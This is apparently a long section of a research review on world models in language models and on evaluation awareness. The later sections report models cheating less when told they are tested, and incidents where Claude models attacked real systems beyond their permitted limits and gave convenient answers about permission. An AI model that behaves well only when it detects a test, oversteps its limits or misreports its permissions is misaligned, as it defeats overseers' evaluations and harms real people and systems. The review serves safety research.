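Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes in a dataset and returns a way of making predictions. Their probe measures how well that algorithm learns, so they could reply that they were never testing a fixed network. How well a network learns should matter to anyone who plans to fine-tune it for new tasks. But finding out what a deployed chatbot represents requires a test that leaves its weights unchanged.

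### Carrying a map over within one prompt

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested carry-over without fine-tuning. Lepori and colleagues placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave language models a long list of the words passed while wandering from one square to the next. They confirmed an earlier finding that the models' activations come to reflect such a grid. They then gave examples of a new rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to another word.

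Open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly failed, reaching about 40% at best on the two-step rule. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some scored above 75% on a 4 × 4 grid, so they could often learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models mostly couldn't use the grid represented in their activations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

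Seven months later, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that performance depended heavily on the prompt. Putting up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with the words in different places, raised accuracy in all nine models they tested, although a probe could read the grid about equally well with or without them. Erasing the grid from the activations also hurt performance more when the solved problems were included, which suggests that the models relied on it more. Matsutani and colleagues caution that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely answers.

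## Inferring a world model from performance

People who use a commercial chatbot can see its answers but usually not its activations, so they can't run probes or edits. Its performance can still be strong evidence of a world model if the tasks are varied enough, or if we know something about how the system learned them. Performance isn't proof for every possible system, because Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a list, could do just as well without a world model.

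### A proof about agents with many goals

The strongest result of this kind is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It uses "world model" in the sense common in reinforcement learning, a predictor of what each action will lead to. For an environment with states s and actions a, this is an estimate of

P(s′ | s, a)

which is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

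The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues call n the goal's depth. They assume that for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as an ideal one.

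They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. For an agent with δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the estimate of a transition with a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. For the same agent and a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice the probability, so an imperfect agent can be ignorant of rare events.

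The recovery procedure is like inferring the odds someone believes in from the bets they accept. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 30% of the time. The experimenter tells it to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. The robot can't change the chance that the door opens, so an ideal robot picks whichever outcome is more likely. If r is 10, it chooses more than 10 openings. As the experimenter raises r, the robot switches at 30, and the procedure estimates the probability as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295. A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

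The proof only needs the agent to be good at a set of these either-or goals, but it does need goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that you can't recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is only good at bringing about immediate results. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For instance, if all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about how likely those effects are.

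They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals up to the greatest depth tested, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

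The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the appendix explains, the agents were built to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. The procedure used only their choices, so the result shows that it can recover a model that an agent already has, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### What "contains" means

The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so it would also apply to an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. Someone could work out the transition probabilities from the table, but nothing in the table would use them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

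A real network can't store a table of that size, so it has to compute its choices. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a reason to expect that a network with many tasks to learn will recover the hidden variables behind its data. The paper compares a network that solves each task directly with one that first works out the hidden variables and then uses them to solve every task. Both can give identical answers, in which case test scores can't distinguish them, but they can still differ in complexity. The paper measures complexity by a function's degree, which is roughly the largest number of input bits that the function has to combine at once.

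For a single task, the direct solution is never the more complex of the two. For several tasks, the network that uses the hidden variables saves at least

Σ deg(hᵢ | Φ) − d²

where d is the number of hidden bits and deg(hᵢ | Φ) is how much simpler task i becomes once they are known. With enough tasks that benefit, the saving is positive, and a learner that prefers simple solutions will recover the hidden variables. Many kinds of network do seem to have such a preference, though nobody has shown that it is strong enough in large language models for the result to apply.

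Language models don't clearly meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem either. A chatbot can't see most of the situation it is dealing with, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn in that case. Some actions are also irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Above all, the theorem requires a known failure rate over a suitable set of goals, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Agents that complete long software tasks probably come closer to the conditions than chatbots that answer single questions. Running the recovery procedure on a language model in a small text game would provide better evidence than citing the theorem.

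### Prediction and hidden states

A base model has no goals to reach, but there is a separate argument that it must track hidden states to predict text well. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. If a reader starts at an unknown point and sees "01", the random digit must be next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a one-half chance of being 0 in both cases. But the digit after that must be 0 in the first case and probably isn't in the second. To predict well beyond the next digit, a model therefore needs to know more about the machine's state than the next digit's probabilities.

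A *belief state* is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates the belief state η by

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of printing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear probe on the network's last layer recovered the fractal. The fractal was still clear when they trained the probe on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

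Another machine printed two random bits and then a third that depended on them. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would merge them. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers, because a probe on the last layer alone would have missed much of this structure.

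These toy machines had few hidden states, whereas ordinary text depends on a huge number of things. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks handle this by keeping a separate belief about each independent factor. Five independent variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10.

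*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the experiment closer to real language. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which subtly changed its choice of words. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average and then moved to a neighbour on a ring. He trained a small transformer on the resulting text and probed it for the belief state. The probe's R² was 0.49, and it picked the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text had been made.

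Much of that score came from recognising the current style of the text. Jerpelea trained a control network on text in which the state could jump anywhere, not just to a neighbour, and it still had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The average activations for the eight states were better evidence that the main network had learned the ring. In that network, the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange them in a ring, but it did not stand out in either control network.

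Together these studies make it plausible that training on prediction produces internal states that track whatever generated the text. But they rely on probes and don't include edits to these states that would show the networks use them. Human writing also depends on the writer's mood, style and mistakes, and a network could track these well and still have a poor model of the events described. The argument also concerns optimal prediction, so it applies less to a network that predicts well but not optimally.

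### Following objects through a story

A more direct test is whether a model can follow events in a text. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves things between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. They asked where an object ended up, or compared a correct continuation of the story with an incorrect one. They gave the same kinds of story to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer.

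On direct questions, people's accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving between three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion weights, were almost perfect at every level of difficulty. Much smaller models also did well at choosing between continuations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% for the smallest model to 89.6% for the largest. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, models begin to match people at 410 million weights.

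The models might have relied on familiar associations, such as keys with boxes. To check, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects' names with invented words such as "pothlard", or with absurd choices such as "volcano". Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, which is good evidence that the models didn't rely on these associations.

The model could still be using a simpler rule. In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer can be found by locating the last mention of someone putting or moving the object and copying the destination. A model that did this would be tracking the object in a minimal sense, but it wouldn't need a representation of the room. A harder test would be a story in which someone puts a key in a box and then carries the box to the kitchen, and the key isn't mentioned again. The comparison with people is also less impressive than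 it sounds, because the readers were under time pressure, while a transformer can look back at every word.

### Language models as simulators

Researchers also ask language models to simulate a text environment. Given a description of the current state and an action, the model has to describe what happens next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and cites a study in which models trained on examples from structured environments predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy. That isn't enough for long simulations, because if every error persisted, the simulator would still be right after 50 steps only about 60% of the time. The survey also reports that a simulator tends to drift from the real environment when an agent reaches states outside the simulator's training data.

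*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on longer simulations. In one part of the benchmark, a program computes exactly how a small world evolves, and the model has to predict which properties change and to what values. The model receives an F1 score, which combines the share of real changes it predicted with the share of its predictions that were right. A perfect score is 1.

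| Task | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|
| Rules spelled out, no feedback | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Rules only described, no feedback | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Rules spelled out, feedback after each action | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Rules only described, feedback after each action | 0.16 to 0.53 |
| Predicting the state 48 time units ahead | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| Predicting the effects of a different action | 0.23 to 0.59 |

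Chen and colleagues infer from the drop in the second row that the models rely on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the world works. But a vague description may not contain enough information to work out the right numbers. Someone who knows only that a tank leaks can't say how much water will be left in an hour, however well they understand leaks. The models were much better at predicting which rules would apply, scoring 0.28 to 0.50.

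The poor scores for long-range prediction are more worrying. Even when models were given the rules, their average score without feedback fell from 0.68 near the start of a simulation to 0.44 near the end. In another part of the benchmark, models had to simulate a world as a story unfolded, and they often got the events right but the causal relations between them wrong. For example, a gate might end up open although nobody had given the guard the card that opens it. These results are evidence that the tested models aren't reliable simulators over long periods. They don't show whether the same is true of the strongest models, because the tests included only smaller models from OpenAI and Google and none from Anthropic.

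### Problems with no published answer

Success is much better evidence when the model can't have memorised the answer. *Representation in large language models* describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated all the codes, so that each colour had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% with the rotated codes, but only 13% when they shuffled the codes at random. A grasp of how the colours relate to each other can explain these results, but memorised pairs can't.

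Chandra and colleagues (2026) did something similar with much harder material in *TheoPhysEval*. They tested AI agents on unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics and let them use all the tools they would have in real work. They wanted problems like those physicists encounter, so they didn't discard a problem just because agents could solve it.

An agent that solves such a problem can't be reciting a published answer, and loose associations between physics words are unlikely to be enough. It probably has methods that carry over to new problems. Solving the problem doesn't show whether those methods involve an internal model of the physical system. A physicist can solve some problems by picturing what happens and others by only manipulating equations. An agent may also use its tools to compute some of what it would otherwise have to simulate internally.

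Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their scores don't show whether the reasoning was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark released in the same month, points out that reaching the right number doesn't make an argument valid. It has 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The second group is closer to a test of the simulator grade, because a system that has learned a standard derivation must work out which steps still hold.

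### Arguments from failure

Sceptics often infer that language models lack a good world model from mistakes that nobody with one would make. Marcus's *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, from June 2025, argues that the models' reasoning failures are part of a deeper failure to form robust models of the world. One of his examples is a generated video of a chess game in which a player reaches across the board and slides the opponent's pawn sideways. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he also cited failures on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. After GPT-5 was released that August, Marcus wrote that the problems he had pointed out remained.

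The best version of this argument is that the rules of chess appeared many times in the models' training data, so if the models still broke them, they can't have been checking their moves against a reliable model of the game. But the video came from a video generator, so it is little evidence about language models. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of understanding. With eight discs, the shortest solution has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, and many people who know the method would make a mistake. Marcus replies that we build computers to be better than people at long, tedious tasks. This is a fair criticism of the system's reliability, but an occasional mistake doesn't show that it lacks a model of the puzzle.

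It is unclear whether models from late 2026 still fail on these particular examples. Results in physics suggest caution about old failures in general. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, by Chung, Gao and colleagues, reported that models could not solve most of its research-level problems. By September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reported that the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation once experts had regraded the answers. The regrading also showed that faulty evaluations had caused some of the apparent failures.

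None of this refutes the view that language models lack robust world models, since models can improve at physics and still break the rules of a game. But evidence for that view should come from current failures, and the weak long-range predictions in Chen and colleagues' benchmark are better evidence than a chess video from 2025.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows about their language (*competence*) from what they say (*performance*). A tired speaker can make a grammatical mistake despite knowing the grammar. Similarly, a language model can fail a task even though it has a world model, or succeed without one.

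A system can have a good world model and still perform badly for other reasons. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure could underestimate the accuracy of an agent's world model if the agent plans badly. In the stories about tidying a room, base models did no better than chance when Drożdż and Heilbron asked them outright where an object was, although they often preferred the correct continuation. Training on instructions improved the direct answers by up to 52 percentage points but didn't improve the choice of continuation. Apparently, the models could already track the objects but couldn't answer in the required format. In earlier studies, text-only models with up to 175 billion weights failed a more artificial task with numbered boxes. Those results alone would have suggested that such models couldn't track objects at all.

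A system can also succeed without the competence the test is meant to measure. The Manhattan network trained on shortest paths gave almost perfect directions until detours exposed its poor map. Success is better evidence of competence when the likely shortcuts would give a different answer, as with the rotated colour codes. If the model fails even though it has all the information it needs and the answer is short, and the errors remain when the experimenter changes the format, it is more likely to lack the competence. A model that puts the key in the same wrong place, whatever the question, may have a coherent but mistaken model of the story, whereas random errors are more likely to come from noise or guessing.

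### Simulating without understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a model might pass all these tests and reliably simulate a domain without understanding it. They take a world model to be an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which these change.

Their first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, one sets up 641 dominoes as the input and knocks over the first. If 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, the dominoes in a certain stretch will fall. They don't fall. Someone who tracked every domino could explain this only by saying that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell either. The better explanation, which isn't about any individual domino, is that 641 is prime.

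Gupta and Pruthi make a similar argument about proofs. A reader can check that each line follows from the earlier ones without seeing why the proof works. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares but struggle to understand it. In physics, someone could picture Niels Bohr's electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi here adopt Karl Popper's view, which implies that this person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

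One reply is that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we may add any state we like, the idea can accommodate every case and explains nothing. This is a good objection to adding states after the fact to save a theory, but it is weaker against the claim that a particular network represents primality, because that claim can turn out to be false. An experimenter could look for a state in the network that separates primes from other numbers, change it, and see whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change accordingly. A network that passed this test would have a representation of primality, which a domino-by-domino simulator lacks, though it might still be unable to explain why being prime matters.

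## Judging claims that a model knows its own situation

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Safety researchers focus most on one part of it, *evaluation awareness*, which is the ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every test and still be dangerous.

People who say that a model "knows it is being tested" may be making any of three claims, which need different grades of world model:

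| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model states facts about itself, such as its name | No world model, because it could repeat sentences it learned in training |
| An internal state tracks whether it is being tested | A map of the current state, though the map may contain only one fact |
| That state guides what the model does | A map that the model relies on and, in a long task, a coherent account of change, so that the state updates correctly as evidence comes in |

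*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape future models. Doing this reliably would require a simulator of the training process. But a model could also write about these effects because its training text contained many discussions of how training works. To tell these apart, an experimenter could change the training rule described to the model and check whether its predictions change correctly.

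### Answering when asked

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure what models know about their own situation. Its more than 13,000 questions, in seven categories, test abilities such as identifying what kind of system is answering, predicting the model's own behaviour, recognising its own writing, and telling whether a passage comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models in the original study scored above chance, and chat models did better than base models. Companies train chatbots to give their own name and maker, so correct answers about these are weak evidence that a model knows anything more about its situation. Questions about how the model itself would behave are harder to answer from memory.

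Needham and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can tell tests from real use. According to Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), they found that leading models could classify transcripts with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

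*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks several questions about each transcript and averages the answers:

P(eval) = (1/K) Σ vₖ

where K is the number of questions and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question k points to a test and 0 otherwise. Seventeen of its 20 questions are direct. The other three avoid the word "evaluation", since the word itself might prompt a model to look for keywords. One of these asks whether the conversation seems to have emerged naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone. This removes one shortcut but asks about style outright, so a good score on it could not show that a model recognises anything beyond style.

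A model that can classify a transcript as a test or real use when asked may not be keeping track of whether it is being tested while it works. Its spontaneous remarks are also a poor measure of its ability to tell the difference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted evaluation awareness than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use.

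A model's remarks about its situation can also be ambiguous. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the level of US models within a few months. In one example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that its scenario was probably fictional. But real users write fiction too, so a model can notice that a scenario is fictional without concluding that someone is testing it.

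### Reading evaluation awareness from activations

Researchers can probe a model's activations for a representation of its situation without asking the model anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for "evaluation", then measured how far the activations from other prompts lay along it. At the best layer in each of the six open models they tested, this measure separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7.

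The models rarely mentioned being tested. A second language model, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe's scores for how much a prompt resembled a test did not reliably predict such remarks. The correlation between scores and remarks never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

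When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations along an "evaluation" direction in some of the models, those models mentioned being tested more often, and the judge's average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects what the models write. However, it came from prompts that mentioned an evaluator, so adding it may only have made words about evaluation more likely. The experiment would be better evidence of a state that guides behaviour if adding the direction had changed a choice unrelated to talking about tests.

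The probe may be detecting only style. Benchmark questions are usually tidy and self-contained, whereas real messages ramble, and that alone could separate their activations. Heidari and colleagues could also examine earlier stages of training for two of the models, and they found the separation already present in the base models. This fits the style explanation, since pretraining could have taught the models to recognise how benchmarks are written, but they could also have learned what benchmarks are for.

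### Crossing the fact with the look

A language model's only source of information about its present situation is its input. If a tester and a real user send exactly the same text, the model's activations will be the same in both cases. So the claim that an internal state tracks whether the model is being tested can only mean that the state responds to good evidence about this, whatever the prompt looks like.

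An experimenter can check this with four kinds of prompt: tidy multiple-choice questions and chatty messages with typing errors, each taken from both tests and real use. The tidy questions look like a test and the chatty messages look real, but the context of each prompt includes reliable information about its origin. For example, a tidy question may appear with ordinary details of the account of a student who pasted it into a homework service. A chatty message may follow a note explaining that a laboratory wrote it for an assessment. The notes need varied wording so that a probe can't succeed by spotting one word.

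The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of prompts that a probe, trained on other material, would classify as tests:

| Prompt | State tracks style | State tracks the fact | State mixes the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, looks real | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Real, looks like a test | 92 | 7 | 46 |
| Test, looks real | 6 | 89 | 52 |
| Test, looks like a test | 95 | 94 | 93 |

To find the effect of actually being a test, we compare tests with real prompts that look the same and average the two differences. If the state tracks style, this effect is ((6 − 4) + (95 − 92)) / 2 = 2.5 points, and the effect of looking like a test is 88.5. If the state tracks whether the prompt is a test, the effect of being a test is 86.5 and the effect of looking like one is 4.5. If it tracks both, the effects are 47 and 41. A study that used only real prompts that look real and tests that look like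 tests would get almost the same result in all three cases.

The same prompts can help test whether the state guides behaviour. Suppose each task offers a forbidden shortcut. If the model takes it in 30% of real cases and 5% of tests, regardless of how the prompts look, its behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. If the rates are 30% for prompts that look real and 5% for those that look like tests, regardless of which they are, its behaviour depends on style. If the rate is 20% throughout, the model acts on neither, even if a probe can detect perfectly whether it is being tested. (These rates are invented too.) To show that the state guides behaviour, the experimenter would also have to edit the state while keeping the prompt the same, because the evidence in the prompt could affect the probe and the behaviour separately.

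Devbunova ran a real version of the probe experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, classified 94.5% of chat messages as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. By the calculation above, format changed its readings by about 97 points and context by about 2. Rewriting messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes detect evaluation awareness better in larger models. Without a control for format, that trend could partly reflect larger models' better grasp of templates.

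A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, wrongly classified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and correctly classified all the conversational ones. Devbunova concludes that this probe had learned the underlying concept.

That seems doubtful, because the conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning dataset, and such lines give little sign of being a test. The probe may have learned to recognise the four sources, partly from traces left by the model that did the rewriting. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as real use. A fairer check would use test and real prompts from sources that weren't used to train the probe.

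### When a model learns that it is being tested

Telling a model that it is in a test changes its evidence about its situation but barely changes how the task looks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

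The style of test prompts can't explain much of that drop, but the line also revealed what the testers were measuring. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of knowing its purpose in tests at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its performance substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A useful control for the Fable experiment would be a line stating that a real customer was recording the agent's behaviour. If cheating fell just as much, the model would be responding to being watched rather than to being in a benchmark.

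Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable decisions during real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, because a model may recognise a test but misjudge its purpose.

Laboratories now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts from an automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. A score of 6 means that an investigator using interpretability tools found an internal state that amounted to treating the situation as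 a test and was connected to a concrete choice.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. The scoring also has a more basic limit. It treats the state as guiding the model, which is the strongest of the three claims in the table, on the basis of someone's reading of the activations. Edits to the state would be better evidence. So would scores for transcripts of ordinary use. If 40% of those also reached 6, the tools would be detecting something other than tests.

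Edits can work when researchers know the state exists. Devbunova describes a study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it was being evaluated, then found a direction whose removal suppressed the difference. This result is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a state.

High evaluation awareness already limits what testers can conclude. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

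### Told that it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about models that made the opposite mistake and treated real surroundings as a test. The testers had told several Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, where they took harmful actions against real systems. In July, Anthropic had explained that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

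The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real after 1% of its actions. It described the surroundings as simulated after 72% and did not address whether they were real after 27%.

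The copies saw the evidence without the original instructions, so some of this difference is reasonable. A model that has good grounds to think it is in a simulation should discount early signs that it isn't. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten clues would make the two about equally likely, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty would make the real internet about 1,000 times likelier. The clues were not fully independent, because a thorough enough replica of the internet would produce all of them. Even so, more evidence should have made the model less sure that it was in a simulation.

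Instead, it became more sure. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That figure fell to around 15% by about the 250th action and later almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% when an automatic summary replaced the model's record of its earlier work. In the terms of the coherence tests, the model reached different verdicts on much the same evidence depending on how it was arranged.

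### A false belief, a missing one, or one not acted on

Mythos 5 may have falsely believed that its surroundings were simulated, had no belief about them until someone asked, or represented them as real, or quite possibly real, and carried on anyway. "Belief" here means an internal state that represents the surroundings as real or simulated and can guide action.

The two other models that Anthropic examined closely are easier to diagnose. An internal research model went through a long period of checking and concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. It later recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. It always stopped when the researchers had started its reasoning with the statement that the situation was real, and never when they had started it with the statement that it was simulated. Its conclusion about the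 surroundings made a difference to its actions, which fits a false belief. (Words placed in a model's reasoning may also work partly as an instruction.)

Claude Opus 4.7 usually stated, correctly, that its target was a real company. Extra evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which it accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes in 75% of cases, but it considered the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always answered that its actions were not permitted. It seems to have had no settled belief about permission and to have given a convenient answer when asked.

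For Mythos 5, the evidence conflicts. When it was about to commit to its plan, it said the system might be real in about 11% of reruns without signs that the system was real, and in about 88% with them. Either way, it went on to act outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns. This counts against explaining its actions by a simple false belief that the system was not real, since changing what it said did not change what it did. But a single line stating outright that the system was on the public internet always stopped it from taking its original route.

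Mythos 5 may have been willing to stop only if it was nearly certain, which would reconcile these results. "Might be real" would then not have been enough, and the fault would lie partly in its belief and partly in how much risk it would accept. Anthropic diagnoses the same two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

A separate incident at UK AISI is harder to explain this way. Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the most serious case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 signs that the person it was about to attack was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four edits, when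 asked, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

The answers came from separate runs in which the model was asked the question, so it may have formed the judgement only then. They may not show a belief that the model held when it attacked and failed to act on. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they answered that it would do harm, but when the question was only whether the person was real, just two of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

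Another weakness of the reruns is that they really were simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right to think that nobody would come to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison for that reason. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it more often recognised that its alignment was being tested. An attack or a refusal in such an experiment therefore doesn't directly show what the model would do to a real person.

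Better evidence would come from reading the state while the model acts, without asking it anything, and then editing it:

| Explanation | Reading during the harmful actions | Effect of editing the state to "real" |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | "Simulated" | The model stops |
| Missing belief | No consistent reading until someone asks | The model may stop, because the edit supplies the belief |
| Belief not acted on | "Real" | The model carries on |

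The probe would first have to pass a test on tasks covering all four combinations of real or simulated surroundings and a realistic or artificial look. Researchers would need to compare the edits with edits of the same size in other directions, to rule out damage to the activations as the cause of any effect. They could also vary the evidence in small steps and record the probability of real harm at which the model stops, which could distinguish a mistaken belief from a willingness to take large risks.

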